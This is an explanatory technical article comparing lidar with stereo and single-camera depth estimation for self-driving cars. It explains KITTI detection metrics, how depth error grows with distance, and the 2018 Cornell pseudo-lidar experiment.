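# Lidar versus camera-only perception for self-driving cars, and the pseudo-lidar result

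## What a self-driving car has to perceive, and how perception is scored

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake in response to what its sensors record. The software needs the position, in metres, of every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian, and developers disagree about which sensors that takes. Tesla relies on cameras facing front, rear, left and right to model the car's surroundings, according to the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also uses radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). Tesla's approach is unusual. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a driving dataset of the same name, noted that most autonomous vehicles combine cameras with range sensors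 such as lidar and radar.

People who favour cameras often cite *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation* (2018), by Wang, Chao and colleagues at Cornell University. They estimated distances from a pair of cameras, converted them into the kind of 3D points that a lidar produces, and fed the points to existing lidar software. Detection scores were several times those of earlier camera methods but still well below lidar's. How much this result supports a camera-only car depends on what the scores measure.

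### From sensor to brake

Driving software traditionally works in stages. Sensors record the scene, and detection turns the recordings into a list of objects, each with a type, position and size. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and speed that avoid them. Some newer systems use a single neural network for most of these stages, but the network still has to extract the same information about the scene, and an error in an object's position still affects steering and braking.

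Distance matters most for braking. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 69 m to stop if the brakes take hold half a second after the decision to brake and then slow it at 7 metres per second squared, a fair figure for dry asphalt. It covers about 14 m in that half second and another 55 m while slowing. If a queue of stationary cars is 69 m ahead but the software places it at 79 m, a car that brakes as late as that estimate allows will start 10 m too late and hit the queue at about 43 km/h. Real planners brake earlier and measure the distance again many times a second, so one bad estimate rarely causes a crash like this. Repeated errors in the same direction are more dangerous. At 50 km/h the same car stops in about 21 m, so errors at long range matter far more on a motorway than in a city street.

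Speed estimates also depend on distance. Software can estimate another car's speed by comparing its positions at two moments, but if the measurements are a tenth of a second apart, a 1 m error in the change in position shifts the estimate by 36 km/h. Tracking the car over many frames reduces this error but makes the estimate slower to respond to changes in speed.

### What each sensor records

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches each pixel. Colour lets software tell a red traffic light from a green one, and fine resolution lets it read signs and pick out small objects. The newest imager that Waymo (2026) describes has 17 megapixels. Pixels don't record distance, so software has to infer it. The image also gets worse in darkness and when rain, ice or dirt covers the lens.

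A lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night. Each returning pulse gives the 3D position of one point, accurate to a few centimetres, and together these points form a point cloud. Lidar records how strongly a surface reflects but not its colour, so it cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one. The points also spread out with distance, so only a handful may land on a faraway pedestrian. Highly reflective signs can distort the point cloud and road spray can obscure it. Waymo says its latest lidar redesign reduces both problems.

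Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through rain, snow and darkness with little loss. It measures distance and, from the change in frequency of the returning wave, how fast an object is approaching or receding. Ordinary automotive radar gives only a rough outline of an object and can make a stopped car hard to tell from a roadside structure. Waymo's "imaging" radar is meant to produce a much denser picture using the same physics.

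### Boxes, overlap and average precision

Researchers compare sensors mainly on 3D object detection, which means finding each road user and drawing a box around it in real space. *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes the box with seven numbers: three for position, three for height, width and length, and one for heading. Driving benchmarks generally ignore tilt. The detector also gives each box a category and a confidence score. For a camera, distance is the critical number because software uses it to compute the sideways and vertical position, so an error in distance moves the box in all three directions.

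The usual measure of whether a predicted box is close enough to the true one is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If the predicted box for a 4 m long car has the right size and heading but sits *d* metres too far along the car's length, the IoU is (4 − *d*) / (4 + *d*). An error of half a metre gives 0.78, and one metre gives 0.60.

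KITTI, the German driving dataset on which the Cornell group tested its method, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, according to the survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021). By that rule the half-metre error passes and the one-metre error fails, because the cut-off is about 71 cm. The threshold for pedestrians is lower, but their boxes are also smaller, so a box 0.8 m deep fails once it is 27 cm out of place.

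Researchers apply the rule in two ways. AP3D, where AP stands for average precision, compares the full boxes. APBEV compares only their outlines in bird's-eye view, the view from above, so it ignores errors in height. If the box that was half a metre off also sits 20 cm too high on a car 1.6 m tall, its 3D IoU drops to 0.62 while its bird's-eye-view IoU stays at 0.78, so it fails under AP3D but passes under APBEV. APBEV is always the easier test because flattening upright boxes can never lower their IoU.

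Average precision condenses all of a detector's boxes into a score from 0 to 100. Suppose the test images contain four real cars and a detector outputs five boxes. Ranked by the detector's own confidence, they look like this:

| Box, most confident first | IoU with a real car | Right at IoU 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.78 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
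| 3 | 0.10 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.00 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of real cars found so far. KITTI now averages the precision at 40 evenly spaced levels of recall, from 1/40 to 1. At each level it uses the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher. Here the first 20 levels give 1.00, the next ten give 0.75, and the last ten give zero because the detector never finds the fourth car. The average is 27.5/40, or 69 on the 0 to 100 scale. If the IoU threshold is raised to 0.7, box 4, which is a metre out, becomes an error, and the same detector's score falls to 50.

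The same thing happens with real detectors. Wang and colleagues retrained AVOD, a detector that combines lidar with camera images, and tested it on KITTI's moderately difficult cars. Its AP3D was 89.2 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but 73.5 at 0.7. Its APBEV at 0.7 was 86.5. A detection score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and whether it was measured in 3D or bird's-eye view. The ranking of boxes also matters, because a false detection ranked near the top lowers precision at every recall level reached after it.

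### The KITTI benchmark

*Vision meets Robotics* describes how Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded the KITTI dataset from a VW Passat estate, which they drove around Karlsruhe in daylight on five days in September and October 2011. The car carried two stereo pairs of cameras, one colour and one greyscale, with the lenses in each pair about 54 cm apart. It also carried a spinning lidar with 64 laser beams, a range of 120 m and a stated accuracy of 2 cm, which recorded about 120,000 points per turn at ten turns a second. The lidar triggered the cameras each time it faced forward, so that images and points would show the same instant, and the team recalibrated the sensors after every day of recording.

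For object detection, the organisers published 7,481 labelled images and 7,518 test images whose labels they withhold. Researchers submit their predictions on the test images to a server that scores them. For development, they usually split the labelled images into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. Most of the Cornell results are validation scores. A team can check those as often as it likes and keep the version that scores best, so a score on the hidden test set is stronger evidence.

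KITTI sorts the objects into three levels of difficulty, and its official page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012), defines them by how an object looks in the image:

- Easy objects stand at least 40 pixels tall and are fully visible, with at most 15% of the object cut off by the edge of the picture.
- Moderate objects may be as small as 25 pixels, partly hidden, and up to 30% cut off.
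- Hard objects have the same minimum height but may be difficult to see and up to 50% cut off. Human annotators missed about 2% of them.

KITTI ranks methods by their scores on the moderate level. Cars must be at least 40 pixels tall in the image to count as easy, and at least 25 to count as moderate. Because an object's height in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, the moderate level includes cars up to 1.6 times as far away. According to Wang and colleagues, easy cars mostly lie within 30 m. A method that scores well on easy cars and poorly on moderate ones usually has trouble with distant cars, partly hidden cars, or both.

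KITTI's images are small by present standards. Geiger and colleagues put them at about half a megapixel after cropping and correction, and Wang and colleagues at 0.4. A distant car therefore covers only a few pixels, which the Cornell group thought might be a key limit on its own results. KITTI was also recorded in one city, in good weather and without night driving, and it labels only what lies in front of the car. Two larger datasets from 2019 fill some of these gaps. Ma and colleagues count 28,130 training frames in nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore, and 122,200 in Waymo Open, from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. Both include night and rain and cover all directions around the car, but neither supplies the stereo image pairs that the 2018 method used. nuScenes also ranks detectors by its own composite score, so its results can't be compared directly with KITTI's.

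KITTI scores come in two kinds because the benchmark changed how it calculates average precision in 2019. Until then, it averaged precision at 11 levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019), a paper from the street-imagery company Mapillary, showed that including zero recall distorts the result. A detector that outputs a single correct box for the entire dataset has perfect precision at zero recall, so it scores 1/11 of the maximum, or 9.09 out of 100. Many published methods that detected cars from a single image scored lower.

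KITTI moved to the 40 recall levels on 8 October 2019, as the Mapillary team had proposed. On the validation images, the change lowered the AP3D score of the team's own model on moderate cars from 14.98 to 7.60. The model's score for drawing flat boxes in the image, an easier task at which it was already strong, barely changed, from 88.64 to 89.22. Because the effect depends on the detector, no fixed factor converts old scores into new ones. Comparing an old score with a new one can make a weak camera method look as if it has declined, or hide real progress. The Cornell scores of 2018 were calculated the old way.

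### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Average precision scores the boxes detected in single images. It does not measure how often a car would hit things, which also depends on how well the software tracks objects over time and whether anyone is there to step in when it fails.

In driver assistance, a person at the wheel watches the road and takes over when needed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver assistance system, at Level 2 on the industry's automation scale of 0 to 5. The driver remains responsible even while the software is driving, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Tesla's customer page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, states that the feature "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers, according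 to Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (2026).

In driverless operation, nobody in the car supervises. Waymo's service works this way at Level 4, meaning without a human driver but only under set conditions, such as within a mapped area. It averaged 3.9 million miles a week with only riders aboard in the second quarter of 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla now also runs robotaxis with no safety monitor, and they had reached 558,000 miles in their best week by late October. The company has promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

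The claim that cameras are enough therefore needs different evidence for driver assistance than for driverless cars. If a camera system misses a pedestrian in low sun, an attentive driver can still brake. In a driverless car, the error goes straight to the planner, and another kind of sensor may be the only thing that could catch it. Waymo says it carries lidar and radar partly because they compensate when the cameras' view is limited. Human drivers can also fail to catch errors. Brian White, a lawyer who handles car crashes, told Osmonbekov that people who rely on driver-assistance software because of slow reactions or failing eyesight are poor backups for it, for the same reasons.

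## How cameras and lidar measure distance, and how their errors grow

A predicted box for a car 4 m long fails KITTI's test once it is about 71 cm too near or too far. Lidar's distance error stays within a few centimetres wherever it gets a usable echo. A pair of cameras stays within the 71 cm limit only at short range, because its error grows with the square of the distance. A single camera can't measure distance from geometry alone and needs extra information.

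### Two cameras

Two cameras mounted side by side record slightly different images. A nearby object shifts a lot between the two images and a distant one hardly at all. This shift, measured in pixels, is called the disparity, and software can use it to compute the object's distance.

Suppose both cameras point straight ahead and their lenses sit *b* metres apart (*b* is the baseline). Both have focal length *f*, which engineers state in pixels here: an object 1 m wide covers *f* pixels at a distance of 1 m. A point *Z* metres ahead of the left camera and *X* metres to its right lands *f·X/Z* pixels to the right of the image centre. The right camera sits *b* metres further over, so in its image the same point lands at *f·(X − b)/Z*. Subtracting one from the other removes *X* and leaves the disparity, *D = f·b/Z*. Turned round, this gives the distance:

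*Z = f·b / D*

Engineers determine the focal length and baseline through calibration, measuring each sensor's position, angle and optical properties beforehand. The formula does not depend on what the object is. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses this as an advantage over single-camera methods, which need learned knowledge of the scene.

The weakness is that disparity shrinks with distance. With KITTI's typical values, a focal length of 721 pixels and a baseline of 0.54 m, a car at 5 m has a disparity of 78 pixels and a car at 50 m has 7.8. Moving the nearer car back by a metre changes its disparity by 13 pixels. Moving the farther one back by a metre changes it by 0.15 of a pixel. Differentiating the formula gives the general rule, where δ*D* is the error in disparity and δ*Z* the resulting error in distance:

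δ*Z* ≈ *Z*²·δ*D* / (*f·b*)

Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the error. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You, Wang et al., 2019), the Cornell group's follow-up paper, compares the distance error from one pixel to the length of a side mirror at 5 m and an entire car at 50 m. The table applies this rule to KITTI's cameras. Its last column gives the IoU for a 4 m car when its box is correct except for a shift along the car's length equal to the quarter-pixel distance error.

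| True distance | Disparity (pixels) | Error if one pixel off | Error if a quarter pixel off | IoU at a quarter pixel off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 78 | 0.06 m | 0.02 m | 0.99 |
| 20 m | 19.5 | 1.0 m | 0.26 m | 0.88 |
| 30 m | 13.0 | 2.3 m | 0.58 m | 0.75 |
| 50 m | 7.8 | 6.4 m | 1.6 m | 0.43 |
| 70 m | 5.6 | 12.6 m | 3.1 m | 0.12 |

The rule is only approximate for errors this large. At 50 m, a disparity one pixel too small makes a car appear 7.4 m too far away, and a disparity one pixel too large makes it appear 5.7 m too near.

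### What a quarter of a pixel does to a detection score

The 71 cm limit applies at KITTI's IoU threshold of 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, the distance estimate for the same car can be off by up to 1.3 m. A quarter-pixel error produces distance errors of these sizes at 33 m and 46 m, respectively. Detection of a car crossing the road ahead fails at a shorter range, because the distance error runs across the car's width instead of its length. If the car is 1.8 m wide, a 32 cm error is enough to miss the 0.7 threshold, and a quarter-pixel error produces that at 22 m.

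A car 1.5 m tall is 40 pixels high at 27 m and 25 pixels high at 43 m, which are KITTI's minimum heights for its easy and moderate levels. A stereo system with a constant quarter-pixel error would place every easy car seen from behind accurately enough to pass the 0.7 overlap threshold, but not the moderate ones beyond 33 m.

A disparity error of a quarter of a pixel is realistic. You et al. compared depth estimates from PSMNet, the stereo network behind the main pseudo-lidar results of 2018, with KITTI's lidar. The median error was 0.11 m for points 10 to 20 m away, 0.36 m at 20 to 30 m, 1.24 m at 40 to 50 m and 2.43 m at 60 to 70 m. Converted back into disparity at the middle of each range, these errors are all between 0.19 and 0.24 of a pixel. The depth error grew because the same disparity error produces a larger depth error at longer distances. The mean errors were much larger, 2.94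 m at 40 to 50 m, probably because of gross mistakes at the edges of objects.

Averaging over the many pixels a car covers doesn't cancel the errors, because they are not independent. Yurong You and colleagues found that stereo usually detects a distant car but places all of it too near or too far. When they fed PSMNet's distances to PointRCNN, a detector designed for lidar, its AP3D for cars at an IoU of 0.7 was 54.0 within 30 m and 6.9 between 30 and 50 m. With real lidar data, the same detector scored 84.0 and 51.5.

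### How a network finds the disparity

Everything above assumes that software can tell which pixel in the right image shows the same point as a given pixel in the left one. Software uses the cameras' calibration to warp both images so that matching points lie on the same row, which limits the search to that row. The simplest method compares the pixels at each possible shift along the row and keeps the shift with the smallest difference.

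PSMNet, which Chang and Chen (2018) introduced in *Pyramid Stereo Matching Network*, replaces raw pixels with learned features. One neural network processes both images and produces, at a quarter of the original resolution, a list of numbers for each location that describes what the image looks like there. It also mixes in averages over larger areas, so that the description of a plain door panel includes something about the car around it. The network then pairs each location in the left image with the locations in the right image at every candidate shift, up to 191 pixels. The resulting block of data, the cost volume, has four dimensions: height, width, disparity and features. Further layers process this block, letting neighbouring locations and neighbouring shifts influence one another, and output a cost for each shift at each pixel. A low cost means a good match. (You and colleagues later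 rebuilt the cost volume on a grid of distances instead of shifts.)

In the last step, PSMNet turns the costs into probabilities and averages all the shifts, weighted by probability, which lets it estimate disparity to a fraction of a pixel. If it assigns 75% probability to a shift of 8 pixels and 25% to a shift of 7, the result is 7.75. This average can go wrong at the edge of an object. If the network gives equal probability to a car with a disparity of 8 and the background with a disparity of 4, the result is 6. On KITTI, that places the point at 65 m, in the empty space between the car at 49 m and the background at 97 m.

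Chang and Chen trained the network on synthetic images, where the true disparity is known exactly, and then on KITTI images whose true disparities came from lidar. A car that drives without lidar may therefore still estimate distance using a network trained on lidar data.

Four situations defeat matching, and Chang and Chen list all of them:

- **Blank surfaces.** On a white lorry or a plain wall, every shift looks about equally good. *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) describes such regions as giving equally poor matches everywhere, so the images hold no information with which to choose.
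- **Repeated patterns.** Railings or a row of identical windows produce several matches that all look right. If the software locks on to the next railing along, the disparity is off by the full spacing between them.
- **Reflections.** A shiny bonnet or a shop window shows an image of something else. That image shifts between the cameras according to the reflected object's distance, so matching it correctly still gives the wrong distance for the surface.
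- **Occlusion.** Near the side of an object, one camera has a view of background that the other does not. For a car at 10 m in front of a wall at 20 m, this strip is about 19 pixels wide on KITTI, and no pixel in it has a correct match.

In such places a network has to guess from context, and newer networks are much better at it. *MonSter++* (2025) describes a network that combines matching with depth estimated from a single image, which helps with reflections, weak texture and distant backgrounds. *Generalization Evaluation of Deep Stereo Matching Methods for UAV-Based Forestry Applications* (2025) compared stereo networks on the occluded regions of KITTI's 2012 stereo images. The worst network was off by more than a pixel for 35% of the pixels there, and the best, which also uses single-image depth, for 12.7%.

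Thin objects and object boundaries remain hard for stereo matching. *MLG-Stereo* (2026) reports that its remaining errors on a standard test are concentrated around structures such as railings and along edges next to weak texture. FoundationStereo, one of the strongest current networks, sometimes smears street lamps that stand against the sky, according to *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection* (2026). Many of these errors have little effect on drawing a box around a car, but they matter more when a self-driving car has to avoid a post.

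### What more pixels and a wider baseline buy

At a given distance, the error is inversely proportional to *f·b*, the focal length in pixels times the baseline. Putting twice as many pixels across the same field of view doubles *f* and halves the error, provided that matching stays equally precise in pixels. Doubling the baseline also halves the error.

Higher resolution and a wider baseline both have drawbacks. You et al. point out that the computation needed for stereo grows with the cube of the resolution, because doubling the resolution doubles the rows, the columns and the shifts to check. A wider baseline widens the occluded strips and makes the two views of a nearby object less alike. Calibration errors also limit the benefit of higher resolution. If one of KITTI's cameras twists sideways by 0.02° relative to the other, every disparity shifts by a quarter of a pixel. On a camera with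 twice the resolution, the same twist shifts disparities by half a pixel, so the error in metres stays the same. Only a wider baseline reduces that error, but it needs a longer mount, which is harder to keep rigid.

*TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) is a highway dataset recorded from a lorry with 8-megapixel cameras about 1.57 m apart, nearly three times KITTI's baseline. The researchers needed long range because a loaded lorry at 120 km/h takes 150 to 200 m to stop. The best of the three stereo networks they trained had a mean error of 2.5 m within 50 m, 8.3 m between 50 and 150 m, and 20 m between 150 and 250 m. But limits on computing had forced them to shrink the images threefold first, which loses about as much precision as the wide baseline gains.

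*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) tested FoundationStereo on new recordings from German cities without training it on them. Its average error was 13% of the true distance within 100 m, 17% between 100 and 200 m, and 18% beyond 200 m, which is at least 36 m. The error grew more slowly than the formula predicts for a constant disparity error, partly because the average disparity error shrank with distance, from 2.2 pixels to 1.2. The averages probably also include large mismatches at short range, which the formula doesn't describe.

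### One camera

A single image gives the direction to each point but not the distance. A point at sideways offset *X* and depth *Z* appears at *f·X/Z* in the image, where *f* is the focal length, so a scene twice as large and twice as far away produces the same picture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, give the example of a photograph of a blank wall, which may be 1 m or 5 m away. Focal length adds another ambiguity, because a nearby object through a short lens can look the same as a distant one through a long lens. Calibration determines the focal length of a car's camera, but the scale has to come from knowledge about the world.

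Monocular depth networks learn from examples to estimate distance from a single image. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) describes the two cues most likely to help on the road. The first is the object's size. If a car is *H* metres tall and covers *h* pixels, its distance is *f·H/h*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. The second is where the object touches the ground. If the camera is *Y* metres above a flat road and the object meets the road *y* pixels below the horizon, its distance is *f·Y/y*, whatever the object is.

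The ground formula has the same form as the stereo formula, with the camera's height in place of the baseline. For a camera 1.65 m up with KITTI's focal length, a car at 50 m meets the road 24 pixels below the horizon, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 2.1 m, a third of the stereo error. The formula requires a flat road, and the software must know where the horizon is. If the camera car's nose dips by half a degree under braking and the software keeps using the old horizon, a car at 50 m appears to be at 68 m.

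Van Dijk and de Croon tested which cue a network called MonoDepth had learned by pasting cars into KITTI images at different sizes and vertical positions. When both changed together, as they would on a real road, the estimated distance changed correctly. When only the position changed, the network still gave roughly the right distance, though slightly too large and with more scatter. When only the size changed, the estimate stayed the same. The network also corrected only partly for camera tilt. It did not reliably register a pasted-in fridge or dog as an obstacle, and neither appeared in its training data. They tested one early network, so the details may not hold for later ones, but a network trained on driving data could naturally learn to rely on a fixed camera above a flat road.

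Later networks train on far more varied images, but scale is still their main weakness. Jiang and colleagues tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes, counting an image as a failure if fewer than half its pixels came within about 25% of the true distance. The best model failed on 7.7% of images. Across all the models, 78.8% of failures had the shape of the scene right and only the scale wrong, so one correct length in the scene would in principle have fixed them. *FoundationGeo* (2026) also notes that networks predict relative depth much more accurately than depth in metres. Driving scenes can be easier. One of the strongest models failed on only 0.3% of the KITTI images when given the camera's focal length.

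How well single-camera networks judge scale at long range seems to depend on training. Ghilotti and colleagues trained such networks on images from their own lorry. The best results were close to stereo, with mean errors of 2.7 m within 50 m, 10.6 m between 50 and 150 m, and 27.5 m between 150 and 250 m. Schwarzkopf and colleagues ran three models without such training. The most accurate model within 100 m was off by 15% at that range, nearly as good as stereo, but by 52% between 100 and 200 m. Another was off by 33% between 100 and 200 m, but by 39% within 100 m. All three underestimated the distance to faraway points.

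A moving car can also compare images taken at different moments, which gives a single camera something like a baseline. When the car moves forward by *T* metres, a stationary point shifts outward in the image from the spot the car is heading towards. If the point was *r* pixels from that spot before and *r′* after, its distance is now *T·r/(r′ − r)*. The car's wheel sensors supply *T*, so the answer comes out in metres. This works well for things beside the road but badly for things straight ahead, where *r* is close to zero. At 100 km/h a car covers 2.8 m in a tenth of a second. In that time, the rear corner of a stopped car 50 m ahead in the same lane, 0.9 m from the line of travel, shifts by about three quarters of a pixel, a tenth of its disparity in KITTI's stereo pair. The formula also fails for moving objects. A car ahead that keeps exactly the same speed does not shift at all, so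 the formula would put it infinitely far away. Software has to handle moving traffic separately, using appearance or position on the road.

### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses instead of comparing images. The distance is *c·t*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between a pulse leaving the laser and its echo reaching the detector. A pulse takes 334 nanoseconds to reach a car 50 m away and return. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm, whether the car is 5 m or 200 m away.

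The *AT128P 128-Channel Hybrid Solid-State Lidar User Manual* (2026), from the Chinese lidar maker Hesai, lists a typical accuracy of ±5 cm for this automotive unit and a precision of 3 cm, meaning that repeated measurements scatter by about 3 cm. With an error of 5 cm, the 4 m car's IoU is still 0.98. KITTI's stereo cameras, with a quarter-pixel error, have an error that small only within about 9 m. Wang and colleagues describe lidar's error as also growing roughly in proportion to distance, but at 50 m it is still 5 cm, compared with 1.6 m for stereo.

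Lidar is limited by range and sparsity. The echo weakens with distance, and makers state range for a dark surface that reflects 10% of the light. For the AT128P lidar, that range is 210 m, and the unit stops measuring at 260 m whatever the surface. A beam that straddles the edge of a car can also produce two echoes, one from the car and one from whatever is behind it. The AT128P can report the first, last or strongest echo, or two of these.

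Lidar points get sparser with distance because the beams spread out at fixed angles. The 64-beam lidar on the KITTI car had about 0.4° between beams, which puts the rows of points 0.35 m apart at 50 m, so a car 1.5 m tall gets about four rows. The AT128P has 128 channels, 0.2° apart vertically, and takes a measurement every 0.1° horizontally at ten frames a second. At 50 m, it puts eight or nine rows of about 20 points on the back of the same car. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter as many points on an object. A pedestrian gets about 14 points at 100 m and three or four at 200 m, each still accurate to a few centimetres but too few to show a shape.

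Newer units produce much denser point clouds. Hesai's *ETX* product page lists a horizontal spacing of 0.06° and a vertical spacing of 0.055° or 0.027°, depending on the version. The denser version would put about 40 points on that pedestrian at 200 m. The page gives a range of 300 m for a dark surface in its specification table but 400 m in the text. Hesai says its AT1440 produces 34 million points a second, about 22 times the AT128P's rate.

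In 2018, Wang and colleagues had to match KITTI's older lidar, which put roughly 45 points on the back of a car at 50 m. The same car covered about 560 pixels in the camera image. Stereo matching could assign a distance to each pixel, but typically with errors of more than a metre.

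## The 2018 Cornell experiment: treating stereo depth as lidar data

In 2018, the best camera-only detectors scored about 10 AP3D on KITTI cars at an IoU of 0.7. One of the leading lidar detectors scored 66, or 73 when it also used camera images. The popular explanation was that distances estimated from images are too imprecise, which seemed plausible because stereo error grows rapidly with distance.

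Wang and colleagues doubted that inaccurate depth was the main reason camera-based detectors trailed lidar-based ones. They had overlaid two point clouds of the same street, one from KITTI's lidar and one computed by the stereo network PSMNet, and the points lined up closely, even for distant objects. (PSMNet's median error at 40 to 50 m was more than a metre, but an error of a metre is hard to spot in a picture of a whole street.) They proposed that the main problem was the form in which detectors received the depth. The best earlier stereo method, MLF-stereo, had already computed a 3D position for every pixel, but it stored these positions as extra image channels alongside red, green and blue, and ran a modified 2D image detector on the result. Lidar detectors worked on points in space, or on a map of those points seen from above. So the group converted the camera's depth estimates into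 points, called them pseudo-lidar, and trained existing lidar detectors on them.

### From two images to a point cloud

The stereo formula turns PSMNet's disparity for each pixel of the left image into a distance *Z*. The pixel's column *u* and row *v* then give the other two coordinates:

*X = (u − c<sub>u</sub>)·Z / f*

*Y = (v − c<sub>v</sub>)·Z / f*

Here *X* is the distance to the right of the camera and *Y* the distance below it. The pixel (*c<sub>u</sub>*, *c<sub>v</sub>*) shows the point straight ahead of the camera. For KITTI's left colour camera, it is near column 610 and row 173.

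Suppose PSMNet estimates a disparity of 19.5 pixels for the pixel in column 900 and row 200. With KITTI's focal length of 721 pixels and baseline of 0.54 m, the distance *Z* is 20.0 m. The pixel is 290 columns right of centre, so *X* is 290 × 20.0 / 721, or 8.0 m. It is 27 rows below centre, so *Y* is 0.75 m. The camera is about 1.65 m above the road, so the point is about 0.9 m up, roughly the height of a car's door handle. An error in disparity always moves a point along the camera's line of sight, so if the disparity is a quarter of a pixel too small, this point moves 26 cm farther away and 10 cm to the right.

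Doing this for every pixel produces a few hundred thousand points, a few times as many as a lidar scan. They cover every visible surface, while the lidar's points lie along 64 separate lines.

Wang and colleagues then made the points more like lidar data. They used KITTI's calibration to convert the points to the lidar's coordinates, since the lidar sits about 8 cm above the camera and 27 cm behind it. They deleted every point more than 1 m above the lidar, or about 2.7 m above the road, which removes treetops and upper storeys but very little of any car or pedestrian. Lidar also measures reflectance, which can't be calculated from disparity, so they set reflectance to 1 for every point.

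### The two detectors

The group fed the points to two lidar detectors with publicly available code, chosen partly because they work very differently.

AVOD, introduced in *Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation* (2017), turns the points into a map made of 10 cm squares, reaching 70 m ahead and 40 m to each side. For each square, it records the height of the tallest point in each of five horizontal slices, plus a measure of how many points the square contains. It processes this map like a six-channel image, combines the result with features from the camera image, and outputs boxes. The six channels don't include reflectance, so setting it to 1 did not affect AVOD.

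F-PointNet first uses a 2D detector to draw a box around each object in the camera image. That box, extended outwards from the camera, encloses a pyramid-shaped region of space. PointNet, a network that processes lists of points without sorting them into a grid, then identifies which points in the region belong to the object and predicts its 3D box.

Both detectors use a camera image even in their lidar versions, so the experiment compares a lidar and one camera against two cameras. This isolates the effect of replacing lidar depth with stereo depth.

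The group kept the settings in the released code but trained both detectors from scratch on pseudo-lidar for the 3,712 training images. A detector trained on real lidar would not have transferred well, because the two kinds of point cloud differ in density. The back of a car at 50 m is 18 squares wide on AVOD's map, and KITTI's lidar puts two or three points in each square. Pseudo-lidar puts about 31 in each, unless depth errors scatter them into other squares, and AVOD's density measure reaches its maximum at 15 points per square.

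AVOD also needs the position of the ground in each image. Its developers had published ground planes for KITTI's training and validation images, but not their method for finding them. The Cornell group instead estimated the plane from pseudo-lidar, using points within 40 m ahead and 15 m to either side that lay between 1.5 m and 1.86 m below the camera. They used RANSAC, a procedure that fits planes to small random samples of points and keeps the plane that fits the most points.

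They also retrained PSMNet, fine-tuning it on the same 3,712 images. The released version was trained on 200 KITTI image pairs, some of which were also in the detection validation set.

### Why the form of the depth matters

Image detectors and AVOD rely on convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3, across an image and combines the values under it into one number at each position. Stacking layers lets each output depend on a larger patch of the image. Convolutions work well when neighbouring pixels are related and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Wang and colleagues argue that a depth map meets neither condition.

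Neighbouring pixels may belong to different objects. If the pixel in column 900 lies on the edge of a car, the pixel in column 901 may show a wall far behind it, with a disparity of 8. That places the wall point 49 m ahead and 20 m to the right. The car and wall points are 31 m apart, but a 3 by 3 filter blends them because their pixels are adjacent.

The other condition fails because objects look smaller in the image as they get farther away. The back of a car 1.8 m wide covers 130 columns of the image at 10 m and 26 at 50 m. An image patch of fixed size might cover only a wing mirror on a nearby car and the whole body of a distant one. Image detectors need special designs to handle these changes in scale.

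On a map seen from above with 10 cm squares, a car 4 m long and 1.8 m wide covers 40 by 18 squares at any distance, and neighboring squares are close together on the road. The map merges points at different heights, but points directly above one another usually belong to the same object. Lidar researchers already knew these advantages. *Multi-View 3D Object Detection Network for Autonomous Driving* (2016) preferred the bird's-eye view to the front view, partly because objects occupy separate places on it and so do not hide one another. The Cornell group applied the same reasoning to depth from cameras.

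To show how convolution distorts a depth map, the Cornell researchers ran one 11 by 11 box filter over the depth map of a scene with four cars. The filter replaces each depth with the average of the patch around it, and five stacked layers of 3 by 3 convolutions draw on a patch of the same size. The researchers then converted the blurred depth map into points and plotted them from above. The cars had stretched far beyond their real length, and a box large enough to hold all the points of one car covered a large area of empty road.

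The stretching comes from averaging depths across an edge. If a car at 20 m stands in front of a wall at 50 m, a patch entirely on the car averages 20 m. Each time the patch moves one column towards the wall, one of its eleven columns changes from 20 m to 50 m and the average rises by 2.7 m. This puts ten columns of points in the empty space between the car and the wall. Distant cars are distorted most because they have more edge for their size. For a car seen from behind at 20 m, about a third of its pixels are close enough to the outline for the patch to reach past it. At 50 m, about two thirds are.

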